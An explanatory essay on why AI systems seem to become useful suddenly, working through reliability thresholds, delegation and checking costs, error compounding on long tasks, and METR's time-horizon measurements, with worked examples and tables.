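# Why AI seems to become useful suddenly, and why expectations lag behind what it can do

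## What it means for an AI system to become useful

Large language models are computer programs that produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them, as do coding agents, which run a model in a loop with tools so it can read, write and test software by itself. Companies release new models every few months, and each usually scores somewhat better than the last on benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. People who use the models at work often describe a more sudden change. They try a system, find it more trouble than it is worth, and then report some months later that it became part of their daily work within a few weeks.

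In *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026), who tests new models and writes about them on his weblog, called the models of November 2025 "incremental improvements" on their predecessors, but said they made coding agents, which until then had made frequent mistakes, "reliable enough to use on a day-to-day basis". The difference was hard to see at first. On the day Anthropic released one of those models, Claude Opus 4.5, Willison (2025) wrote in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* that he had switched back to an older model partway through a job and kept working at the same pace. He could barely detect the change over a weekend, yet it seems to have altered how he worked for the following year.

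### Capability, reliability and the cost of checking

Much of the confusion comes from using the word "ability" for several things. Here, capability means what a system can do at least some of the time under good conditions, and reliability means how often it succeeds at a given kind of task when asked.

Suppose a small office has an assistant that drafts replies to a hundred customer letters a week. Its drafts might be right 60% of the time, or 90%, or 99%. In all three cases the assistant can write a good reply and would look much the same in a demonstration, but the office's workload would differ. At 60%, someone has to read every draft and rewrite forty of them. At 90%, someone still has to read all hundred but rewrites only ten. At 99%, only one draft is bad, and the office may start to wonder whether it needs to read them at all. Going from 90% to 99% adds only nine points, compared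 with thirty for going from 60% to 90%, but it cuts the number of bad drafts tenfold rather than fourfold.

Researchers can separate capability from reliability by giving a system the same task several times. One score counts the task as solved if any attempt succeeds, and another counts it only if every attempt does. If attempts are independent, an assistant that succeeds 60% of the time has about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries, but only about an 8% chance of succeeding all five times. Raising its success rate to 90% barely changes the first score but raises the second to 59%, and at a 99% success rate the second reaches 95%, so someone who tracked only the first score would miss most of the improvement.

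In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of repeated test on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with five runs per task on two benchmarks, one of general assistant work and one of simulated customer service. They found that agents that can solve a task often fail to solve it consistently, and that reliability improved only a little over the period while accuracy rose. They define reliability more broadly than the definition above, combining consistency across runs, tolerance of rewording and faults, and how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results. Their measure deliberately excludes the average success rate, so it can improve little even when success rates rise.

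The broader notion still matters because it affects how much time or money it takes to check the output. If ten letters in a hundred are bad and all ten concern refunds, the office can read the refund letters and post the rest. If the bad letters could be about anything, someone must read all hundred. Real systems seem to fall between these two cases. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near the limit of its ability, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This is one form of uneven ability, in which a system does well on some tasks and fails on others that look equally hard to a person.

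A system's practical usefulness is its benefit to the user minus the time and effort of instructing, checking and correcting it. In a note on the limits of its own measurements, METR (2026) listed the human time that one would have to count for programming: writing prompts, waiting for the output, checking it, and writing code by hand where the system falls short. The usefulness threshold is the reliability at which using the system for a task becomes better than not using it. It depends on the task and the user as much as on the system. Rabanser and colleagues observe that if an agent gets one task in ten wrong and nobody can predict which one, people may still find it helpful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works alone. METR puts the threshold at 98% or more for some tasks where errors are serious and hard to spot. The office has two thresholds, one for drafts that somebody reads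 before they are posted and a higher one for drafts that are posted unread.

A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%, where length means the time a skilled human takes. METR estimates it by timing human experts on software tasks, then fitting an S-shaped curve to the system's chance of success as the tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. The horizon measures how difficult a task the system can manage, not how long the system runs, which is usually much shorter.

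Measured horizons have doubled every six to seven months over the long run on METR's figures, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly ...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rapid improvement continues. But a 50% horizon of four hours means that a system succeeds at about half of four-hour jobs, not that anyone can hand those jobs over to it. The estimates are also imprecise. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR gave 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to over twenty. Measuring a 99% horizon, which is closer to what unsupervised work needs, would take around 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length, far more than METR had. The measure is therefore least informative at the high success rates that matter most for handing work over entirely.

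### Four explanations of a perceived jump

A perceived jump is a report by users that a system became much more useful within a short time. Taken alone, such a report leaves the cause open. There are four candidates:

1. Steady progress crosses a usefulness threshold.
2. The underlying progress speeds up.
3. Access, tools or attention change while the model changes little.
4. The measure turns a smooth change into a sharp one.

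*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) formalizes the threshold explanation. It models a worker who chooses the probability *d* of handing a task to an AI system and the effort *s* to spend on checking the result. For a given amount of checking, the worker's expected payoff is *f*(*s*)·*d* + *g*, where *g* is the payoff from doing everything by hand and *f*(*s*) is the net gain or loss from handing over. Because this payoff is linear in *d*, the best choice is to hand over nothing if *f* is even slightly negative and everything if it is slightly positive. A small improvement in the system, or in the worker's skill at spotting its errors, can therefore move the worker from handing over nothing to handing over everything. The model has a similar switch between handing work over with checks and handing it over without them.

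In this model, people's behaviour changes suddenly, but the benefit grows gradually from zero because the two ways of working are worth exactly the same at the threshold. The threshold therefore easily explains why people suddenly start using a system, but less easily why they suddenly find it much better. Explaining that probably requires another factor, for instance that users try the system again only every few months and see all the accumulated progress at once. The model is also theoretical and assumes a rational worker, whereas real people may be slower or more erratic.

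The threshold explanation is more likely to fit a real case if reliability on the relevant tasks kept rising along its earlier trend through the date of the jump, and if users say that the number of corrections fell below what they could tolerate. Willison (2026) describes something close to this in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*: earlier models needed correcting often enough that the agent was not clearly saving him time. People who need different amounts of effort to check the output should also reach their thresholds at different dates. If thousands of them report a jump in the same fortnight, either their thresholds are very close together or something else made their reports coincide.

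If progress itself sped up, the change should show in a measure with no built-in threshold, such as pretraining loss, which records how badly a model predicts text it has not seen and can fall by any amount. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models, tested on the company's own code. They found that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. This is the right kind of evidence for acceleration, but the line they fitted bends in February 2026, about three months after the models that Willison described. The figures therefore give more support to acceleration behind the jumps that users reported later in 2026 than behind the one he reported. They also cover only one company's models, and loss is only an indirect measure of how well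 a model does a job.

Much of what happened in the winter of 2025–26 also fits the access explanation. *November Inflection* (2026), a note on the software writer Martin Fowler's website, credits Claude Opus 4.5 together with Claude Code, the tool that ran it as a coding agent, and adds that the Christmas break gave people who were normally too busy a couple of weeks to try the new models. Willison recorded that Opus 4.5 was also cheaper, at $5 per million tokens of input (tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes), down from $15 for the previous Opus. The tool, the free time and the lower price could all have made AI more useful to people without a better model. To measure how much the better model contributed, one could run the old model in the new tool, or the new model in the old tool, and compare how often each combination succeeds. A jump that follows a holiday,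 a price cut or a new tool also points to access, particularly if the model had been available for months. Claude Code was already nine months old by November, which is evidence against giving the tool all the credit.

The fourth candidate, the measurement explanation, comes from a dispute among researchers over "emergent abilities", skills that seem absent in smaller models and then appear abruptly in larger ones. Wei and colleagues described such abilities in 2022, and Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of them came from the scoring. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the exchange. For example, a test might require an answer ten symbols long and give credit only if all ten are right. If the chance of getting each symbol right rises from 80% to 90% to 95% to 99%, and the errors are independent, the score rises from 11% to 35% to 60% to 90%. Modest gains on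 each symbol can therefore look like the sudden appearance of a skill.

The choice of score does not explain every abrupt change. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, accepts that it explains some reported cases, but cites others in which the transition is also sharp in continuous measures. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, describes an example. Gu and colleagues trained models on invented biographies mixed into a large body of web text, and found abrupt changes in how much the models learned, both as the models grew and as the share of biographies rose. The changes remained when the researchers measured loss rather than right and wrong answers.

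The natural test is therefore to score the same outputs again with partial credit and see whether the jump remains. However, an all-or-nothing score may misrepresent a model's gradual learning and still accurately reflect how useful the model is in practice. If a nearly right result is worthless to the user, as with a bank transfer, the sharp rise is a usefulness threshold. If the user can fix a nearly right result in a minute, the sharp rise comes from the scoring method.

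In practice the four can combine, and I would expect most cases to involve more than one.

A small gain in reliability may bring an AI system close to the point where many people would find it useful, and two quiet weeks may then give them all the chance to notice. Users cannot always tell how much has changed. A year after Opus 4.5, Willison was getting more done than ever with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 but could not decide whether it was another turning point or an incremental improvement.

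### Two kinds of expectation

An expectation about AI can also be either a belief about what AI can do now or a belief about what it will do by a given date, and the two are easy to confuse. Anyone can check the first today by giving a system a task, but the second can't be checked until that date. Either can be too low or too high.

An expectation lag is the amount by which people underestimate what AI can do at a given date. A belief can be only days out of date and still be too low. In a talk on 25 September 2026, Willison reassured his audience that making a game fun was still a human skill. He had tested this in August, and the games were dull. His belief was fair for the models available then, but Anthropic had released a better one, Claude Opus 5.5, three days before the talk. When he later asked that model to make one of his games more fun, he found that it worked.

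People can also overestimate what AI can do now. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with the horizons that OpenAI and Google reported from work inside the companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated figures were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Part of that gap must come from comparing tidy, self-contained tasks with messy real ones, so it does not show that the benchmark results are false. But someone who read those results as a description of office work could greatly overestimate what AI can do there.

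Forecasts also miss in both directions. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalled seeing reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a 50% time horizon of eight hours by that August. GPT-5, released that month, reached a little over two hours. Fifteen months later, progress was instead faster than expected. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) called the current speed-up of AI research by AI "very unexpected" and moved their forecasts earlier. Their surprise rests on METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, so the size of their error is uncertain.

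Willison made both mistakes in his predictions for 2026. He predicted it would become undeniable that language models write good code, and by September he thought this had come true and looked unambitious. He also predicted a disaster in which attackers would hijack coding agents and cause real economic damage, which had not happened by September.

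## Why a steady gain in reliability can bring a sudden gain in usefulness

Andy Jones, a researcher at Anthropic, argued for the threshold explanation in his December 2025 essay *Horses*. He wrote that steam engines improved by about 20% a decade for two hundred years, and for most of that time this made no difference to horses. The United States still had about 25 million horses in 1920, but about 90% of them disappeared within a generation. Chess programs gained about 50 points a year for forty years on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. A grandmaster who won nine games in ten against a program was losing nine in ten a decade later. Jones also described a sudden change in his own job, where he and other early employees answered about 4,000 questions a month from new colleagues in 2024. Claude became good enough to answer some of them that December, and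 six months later about 80% of the questions had stopped coming to him.

The chess claim is the easiest to check because the Elo scale has a formula for expected results. If *D* is the program's rating minus the grandmaster's, the program's expected score per game is 1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400)), where a draw counts as half a win. A program 1,000 points behind scores about 0.3%, and a year's gain of 50 points adds about 0.1 percentage points. Near equality, the same gain adds about seven percentage points. So steady progress does change results fastest when the two sides are nearly equal.

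Jones's numbers don't quite fit together, though. To go from losing 90% of its games to winning 90%, a program must climb from 382 points behind to 382 points ahead. That is about 763 points, which would take 15 years at 50 points a year, not the ten Jones gives. Ten years would raise its expected score from 19% to 81%. Fifteen years is short compared with the long period of improvement before it, but it is more than a third of the forty-year record and would hardly have seemed sudden to anyone playing at the time.

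The comparison with horses is imperfect because engines never had a single fixed threshold to pass. Farmers replaced horses farm by farm, as prices, wages and roads changed. In *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* (2014), the economists Rodolfo Manuelli and Ananth Seshadri argued that the slow spread of tractors on American farms between 1910 and 1960 made economic sense, because tractors kept getting better and horses, which needed more labour, became unprofitable only as wages rose. On this account, a good part of the "sudden" change came from conditions other than the engine itself, such as rising wages.

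Jones's own job is closest to the cases that matter here, but the count of questions should be interpreted carefully. Claude was soon answering about 30,000 a month, over seven times as many as he and his colleagues ever had, so most of them can't have been questions that a person would otherwise have answered. The count also doesn't show how many answers were right, or explain why people would switch at one level of reliability rather than another. Explaining that takes a small calculation.

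### When delegating starts to pay

Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand. Giving it to an AI system takes 5 minutes of instruction, and checking the result takes 25. The check catches 80% of failures, and the user then does the task by hand. The other 20% slip through, and each of those costs 600 minutes to put right later. Let *p* be the system's reliability. With checking, the user's expected time in minutes is

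5 + 25 + (1 − *p*)(0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 600) = 30 + 168(1 − *p*).

Without checking, it is 5 + 600(1 − *p*). Delegating with a check is better than doing the task by hand once *p* passes about 0.82, and delegating without a check becomes the best option above about 0.94.

| Reliability *p* | Minutes with checking | Minutes without checking | Cheapest course | Minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 114 | 305 | by hand | 0 |
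| 0.80 | 64 | 125 | by hand | 0 |
| 0.90 | 47 | 65 | delegate and check | 13 |
| 0.95 | 38 | 35 | delegate unchecked | 25 |
| 0.99 | 32 | 11 | delegate unchecked | 49 |

An extra percentage point of reliability saves this user no time below 82%, 1.7 minutes per task between 82% and 94%, and 6 minutes per task above 94%. Someone who tried the system at 50% and again at 80% would therefore be right to reject it both times, even though its failures had fallen by more than half. The time saved grows gradually from zero at 82%, but the four points from 95% to 99% save nearly as much as all the earlier gains combined.

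The thresholds depend heavily on the other numbers.

| Change to the example | Delegating pays above | Skipping the check pays above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| The check takes 5 minutes | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| The check takes 5 minutes and catches every failure | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| The check takes 50 minutes | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| A missed failure costs 6,000 minutes | 0.98 | 0.995 |

A quick and complete check has by far the largest effect. With one, a system that fails four times in five is worth using, which is why formal proof, where a computer checks every step, matters so much in mathematics. When checking takes almost as long as doing the work, the user skips the middle stage and goes straight from working by hand to accepting results unread, once reliability reaches about 91%. When errors do enough harm, a system can be 97% reliable and still not be worth using.

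The example treats every missed failure as equally bad. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, notes that failures of AI agents often vary widely in severity; most are harmless and a few are catastrophic. Suppose nine in ten missed failures waste no time and the tenth wastes 6,000 minutes. The average loss is still 600 minutes, so the thresholds don't change. But a user who delegates 50 tasks to a 90% reliable system without checking the results has about a 60% chance of encountering no serious failures, and could easily conclude that the system had crossed the threshold when it had not.

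### How errors compound over long tasks

A small gain in reliability matters more in long tasks, because a job with many steps can fail at any of them. If a job has 100 steps that must all succeed, and failures are independent, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes the job about 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). At 99.9% per step, it finishes about 90% of the time (0.999^100 ≈ 0.90). In a test of single steps, the difference is less than one percentage point and would be easy to miss.

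In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) turned this into a model of METR's time horizons. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would take. Its chance of success then halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount, like the decay of a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon is its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's, which helps explain why a system that can do one day's work can't reliably do two.

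In this model, the horizon at success rate *p* is ln(*p*)/ln(0.5) times the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is therefore about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about 1/69 of it. An agent with a 50% horizon of four hours would have an 80% horizon of 77 minutes and a 99% horizon of about three and a half minutes. Since 69 is slightly more than 2^6, the horizon must double about six times for a system to go from doing a given task half the time to doing it 99% of the time. Ord put the delay at about four years, assuming that horizons double every seven months.

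Combining the two calculations shows how steady progress would look to the user in the example, whose task takes an hour. Delegating saves nothing while the 50% horizon is two hours or less. It saves 3 minutes a task at four hours, 16 at eight, 30 at sixteen and 42 at thirty-two. The savings rise fairly quickly after a long period of no benefit, even though the underlying trend never accelerates. But the rise from 3 minutes to 42 still takes three doublings, or 21 months at Ord's rate. Thresholds and compounding can concentrate the gain in usefulness from many years of progress into a year or two. Something else probably has to contribute for the change to happen in the few weeks that users describe.

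Ord found that the constant-rate model fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own S-shaped curve, with one free parameter instead of two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model METR had tested at the time, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. That ratio is about a quarter, while the constant-rate model predicts a third, but the difference is within the margin of error. The constant-rate model fitted human results less well. People succeeded on about half of tasks lasting an hour and a half, so a constant rate predicts about 6% success at twelve hours, but their actual success rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting their own earlier mistakes, or that the figure mixes people of different ability.

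Ord changed his mind about the AI systems too in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). He accepted a reanalysis that let the failure rate vary with a "shape" parameter, *k*. The rate is constant if *k* is 1 and falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1. Every AI model had a *k* below 1, typically about 0.6, and humans had a *k* of 0.37. For the same 50% horizon, a lower *k* means better results on very long tasks and worse results on short ones. With *k* at 0.6, the 99% horizon is roughly 1/1,200 of the 50% horizon, and the delay grows from six doublings to ten. But METR's curve fits the data slightly better and gives a 99% horizon about twenty times longer. Ord concluded that horizons at 99%, the level much useful work needs, are "deeply uncertain".

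Another problem is that both curves average over tasks of different difficulty, so they may not show how the failure rate changes during a task. Suppose half of all tasks are hard and half are easy, and the failure rate per minute is constant within each task but higher for the hard ones. Short tasks of both kinds produce failures, but the successes at greater lengths come mostly from easy tasks. The average curve then looks as though the failure rate falls, although it is constant in every task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved more generally that no curve of the kinds that Ord or METR fitted, however accurately measured, can rule out a failure rate that rises during a task.

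Zhao also tested whether the same steps become harder when the task is longer. The task was a chain of small sums, in which each answer feeds into the next. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempted 100 chains eight times each. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain had 24 steps, but only in 573 of 800 when the chain had 48. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, had a larger drop of 31 percentage points when chains grew from 48 steps to 96. For Qwen3-8B, most of the drop seems to have come from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. These are small models on an artificial task, so the effect may differ in size for office work. But the results suggest that multiplying success rates measured on short tasks can overestimate success on long ones.

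The results of repeated runs also differ from the simple model's predictions. If all tasks had the same constant failure rate, succeeding four times in a row would be as hard as succeeding once on a task four times as long, so the horizon should shrink by a factor of four. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's runs which found that it shrinks by a factor of only 2.3 to 2.4. Another analysis found that repeated runs of the same task all had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if successes and failures were independent. Failures are evidently concentrated on particular tasks, as they were for GPT-5, which helps users who know which tasks those are.

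### Knowing where the errors fall

The break-even calculation assumed that the user knows *p*. But *p* varies from one request to the next, and most people know at best its average. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) treats this as the main obstacle to adoption. He compares a system's knowledge to a bridge. The pylons are tasks the system can do, and the planks between them sag more the longer they are. If spans of 2 metres alternate with spans of 8, the average span is 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. A walker who tolerates at most 6 metres would be right to stay off, even though the average span is only 5.

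In the full model, tasks lie along a line and the correct answer drifts at random from each task to the next. The system has the correct answer at scattered points, with an average of *λ* points per unit of length, and interpolates between them. At a distance *d* into a gap of length *X*, its expected squared error is *d*(*X* − *d*)/*X*, which is zero at both ends and largest in the middle. Because a randomly chosen task is more likely to fall in a long gap, a user's expected squared error is 1/(3*λ*), twice the average for a gap of mean length.

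Let *q* be the error at which relying on the system just breaks even. It is higher when mistakes do less harm or are easier to verify. A user who cannot tell good answers from bad should adopt the system only if *R* = 3*λq* is at least 1, and then gains 1 − 1/*R* per task, out of a possible 1. Improvements to the system bring this user nothing while *R* is below 1, and bring the most when *R* is just above 1. Doubling *R* from 1 to 2 delivers half of the possible gain, and the next doubling adds only a quarter.

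A user who can see the likely error of each answer has no such threshold, because they can rely on the good answers, ignore the rest and gain something at any level of *R*. At *R* = 1, where a user without that knowledge only breaks even, Gans's formula already puts the gain at about a third of the maximum. Adoption can therefore be delayed until people learn where the errors fall, which Gans shows can take a long time when tasks differ in many ways at once. Some perceived jumps may also come from users working out what to ask for while the model stayed the same. These jumps should be grouped with the effects of access and attention rather than those of rising reliability.

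Better systems don't remove the unevenness in this model. Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker still covers 80% of the distance on the long ones. Average scores may overstate a system's reliability, depending on how the benchmark picks its tasks. If its mix of tasks matches what users ask for, the average already gives the long spans their proper weight. Real requests may also cluster where training data are plentiful, in which case users would meet fewer errors than Gans predicts.

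A system could help by flagging its own doubtful answers. Rabanser and colleagues measured two aspects of this separately from accuracy. Calibration is whether an agent that reports 80% confidence succeeds 80% of the time. Discrimination is whether it reports more confidence on the tasks it got right than on those it got wrong. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and reports 90% confidence on each is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which results to check. Recent models were noticeably better calibrated than older ones. Discrimination had generally improved on customer service tasks, but not on the general assistant benchmark, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

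Their measure of consistency shows how much this sort of reliability can differ from success. For each task they take the share of successful runs, *s*, and compute (2*s* − 1)². A task the agent solves in three runs out of five scores 0.04, while one it always solves or always fails scores 1. It makes sense to score consistent failure highly because predictable failures are easier to work around, as with the office's refund letters. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways of going about a task.

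### When one weak step holds back the rest

Most jobs combine several tasks, and a mistake in one can spoil the others. Following a 1993 paper by Michael Kremer, economists call this O-ring production, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay on the idea, gives the examples of a cook who follows most of a recipe and a drummer who is on the beat most of the time.

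If a system does nine steps of a ten-step job correctly 99% of the time and the other step only half the time, it gets the whole job right 46% of the time. Improving the nine good steps to 99.9% raises that to 50%, while improving only the weak step to 99% raises it to 90%. The tenfold cut in errors on nine steps is progress, and it would raise the score on a benchmark that averaged over the steps, but the user would barely notice it. The user gets the full benefit of progress on those nine steps only when the weak step improves.

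Gans and Goldfarb (2026) add in *O-Ring Automation* that when some of a worker's tasks are automated, the worker can spend more time on the rest and do them more carefully. Because the qualities of all the tasks multiply together, this changes the value of automating each remaining task. In their model, firms may have to automate several tasks at once or none, even while the machines improve smoothly.

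The time spent checking is another reason to automate steps in bundles. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model a job as a sequence of steps. A person can let the AI run several steps in a row and inspect only the final output. If inspecting one attempt takes time *t* and the steps succeed with probabilities *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on, the expected time is *t* divided by the product of the *q*s, because the person repeats the attempt until it works. A longer chain needs fewer inspections but fails more often. Suppose ten equally reliable steps can run either as two chains of five or as one chain of ten, and each inspection takes the same time. The single chain is quicker once each step succeeds more than 87% of the time, so a tiny improvement around that point changes how people organise the work.

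The order of the steps also matters. In one of their examples, each step takes 5 minutes by hand or 1 minute to supervise. The AI always succeeds at the easy half of the steps and succeeds one time in ten at the hard half. A job of ten steps takes 50 minutes by hand. If easy and hard steps alternate, the best use of AI cuts this to 30 minutes. If the easy steps come first, the AI can do them as one chain with a single minute of supervision, and the total falls to 26 minutes.

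Demirer and colleagues argue that small improvements in AI may do little until it reaches a threshold at which firms abruptly reorganise work. Firms' costs need not change abruptly, because the old and new arrangements cost the same at that threshold. The researchers also looked for chains in real work by combining a US database of occupational tasks with Anthropic's records of how people use Claude. People tended to give AI adjacent steps, and they were more likely to give it a particular type of step in occupations where they also gave it the neighbouring steps. This supports the idea of chains, but the researchers relied on a language model to put each occupation's tasks in order, and neighbouring tasks may go to AI together simply because they are similar.

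### Why many thresholds might add up to a smooth rise

All these arguments concern one user with one kind of task. The most serious objection is that thresholds differ across users and tasks, so many sudden changes at different dates should add up to a gradual one.

Economic models of automation tend to support the objection. In *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, Benzell and Myers (2026) model workers who choose whether to do a task themselves or delegate it. Because the workers differ in skill at each task, the same machine is worth using for some and not for others. Demirer and colleagues show that although individual firms in their model reorganise abruptly, an economy of differing firms can still follow a standard smooth production function. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) conclude that automation is always slow in the long run, even if it eventually reaches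 every task, as the share of tasks left to people shrinks ever more gradually. Ord makes a related point about forecasts in the July 2026 interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, where he lists the assumption that capabilities arrive together as a common error.

For example, the American telephone company AT&T took nearly a century to replace its switchboard operators with automatic switching. Much of its business had developed around the operators, and the machines paid for themselves in large markets well before small ones. Each exchange changed over on a definite date, but those dates were spread over decades.

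How much the differences between people matter depends on how widely their thresholds are spread relative to the size of each improvement. Suppose a system becomes useful to each person once its time horizon reaches that person's threshold, and a new release lengthens the horizon by 50%. If the thresholds are spread evenly, measured in doublings, over a factor of a thousand, the release makes the system useful to about another 6% of people. If they are spread over a factor of two, it makes the system useful to another 58%.

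AI becomes reliable enough to be useful to many people at around the same time when they do similar tasks and check the results in similar ways, as do programmers who use the same languages and run automatic tests. The effect is stronger when everyone relies on the same model, because improving one weak step then removes the same obstacle for all of them. Farboodi and colleagues find that the short-run path of automation depends on how much data from one task help with others, which allows for bursts even when automation is slow overall. AI companies also release improvements in steps. A model may improve a little every day during training, but users get several months of progress at once when it is released. AI then becomes useful on the same day to everyone who needed more reliability than the old model had but no more than the new one has.

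When a model is released to everyone at once, all the users whose thresholds it meets can start using it at the same time, but thresholds may still vary widely between users. If they do, each release should win over a modest share of users, and different people should report a breakthrough with every new model. Jones's new colleagues had very similar thresholds. They worked at one company, asked much the same questions, and all got access to the same model at once. Within six months, they had switched to asking Claude most of their questions. American farmers in 1920 had different land, different wages and a choice of many tractors, and they were still replacing their horses thirty years later.

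## Is the underlying progress gradual?

The threshold explanation works only if reliability rose at about the same pace before, during and after the perceived jump. If the systems suddenly improved faster, that would be enough to explain why users noticed, without a threshold. Most arguments about the pace of improvement start with METR's time horizons.

### How METR turns test results into hours

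To measure how long a task is, METR says it pays professionals in software, machine learning and security to attempt it with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that about four people typically try each task, but that in 29% of cases METR had too few usable results and used an expert's figure instead. The professionals start each task without knowing the project, so someone who already knew it would probably need less time.

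Each AI system then makes six attempts at each task, and an automatic scorer passes or fails every attempt. For each system METR fits the curve

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*,

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time, and *α* and *β* are the two numbers to be fitted. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, so every doubling of the task's length divides the odds of success by the same factor. The 50% horizon is the length at which the odds are even, and the 80% horizon is the length at which they are four to one.

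*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that by March 2026 METR put these horizons at about 55 and 20 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with the 59 and 15 that Ord had used. The newer figures imply that *β* is about 0.95, so the odds of success fall by a factor of 2.6 each time task length doubles. The curve then predicts 72% success on 27-minute tasks, 28% on 110-minute tasks, and 99% only on tasks of about two minutes.

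Two numbers determine the whole curve, so the 80% horizon depends partly on the 50% horizon. METR points out that a system's 80% horizon can even fall when it gets better at the tasks it usually fails, because better results on long tasks flatten the whole curve.

### From seven months to under four

METR's first paper, in March 2025, found that the time horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the test set from 170 tasks to 228 and gave new estimates for 14 models. The long-run doubling time hardly changed, but growth in recent years looked faster.

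| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

(The 2019 figure for the new tasks borrows the old estimates for the three earliest models.)

Growth is faster when measured from a later starting date, so the line on METR's chart has probably bent upwards. Changing the set of tasks also made the line steeper. With the new set, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

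The choice of tasks changes the measured rate of progress between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which came out about three and a half months apart in 2025. Their horizons were 138 and 289 minutes on the old tasks, a doubling in a little over three months. On the new tasks they were 214 and 320 minutes, a doubling in about six months. Opus 4.5 was one of the November models that programmers remember as a turning point, but on METR's new and better set of tasks it was no further ahead of GPT-5 than the old trend would suggest. The margins of error are still wide enough to hide a real jump. For Opus 4.5 alone, the interval runs from under three hours to over twelve.

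Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released only two and a half months later, was even harder to measure. METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that the interval was so wide because the best models could already do nearly all the tasks in the set. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours. In a note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) reported that fixing one mistake in the curve fitting had cut its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones. By May, METR was warning on its website that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

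METR's update of 20 November 2026 added tasks that would take people far longer, along with more open-ended work on which models did less well, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. The change from seven months to 3.6 doesn't show that the doubling time halved between 2025 and 2026, because the tasks changed and the January figures had already shown a doubling time shorter than seven months for models released since 2024.

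A straight line on this chart is gradual only in the sense that the horizon grows by the same ratio in every period, because the vertical axis is logarithmic. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it takes 41 months to grow from one minute to an hour and only 21 more to reach eight hours. The second period adds seven times as many minutes as the first. Someone who wants to hand over whole afternoons of work would therefore see almost no benefit for years and then a great deal.

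For models up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted much better than a straight line in minutes, and better than a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a definite date. The choice is less clear with newer data. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* found that four reasonable growth curves fitted about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

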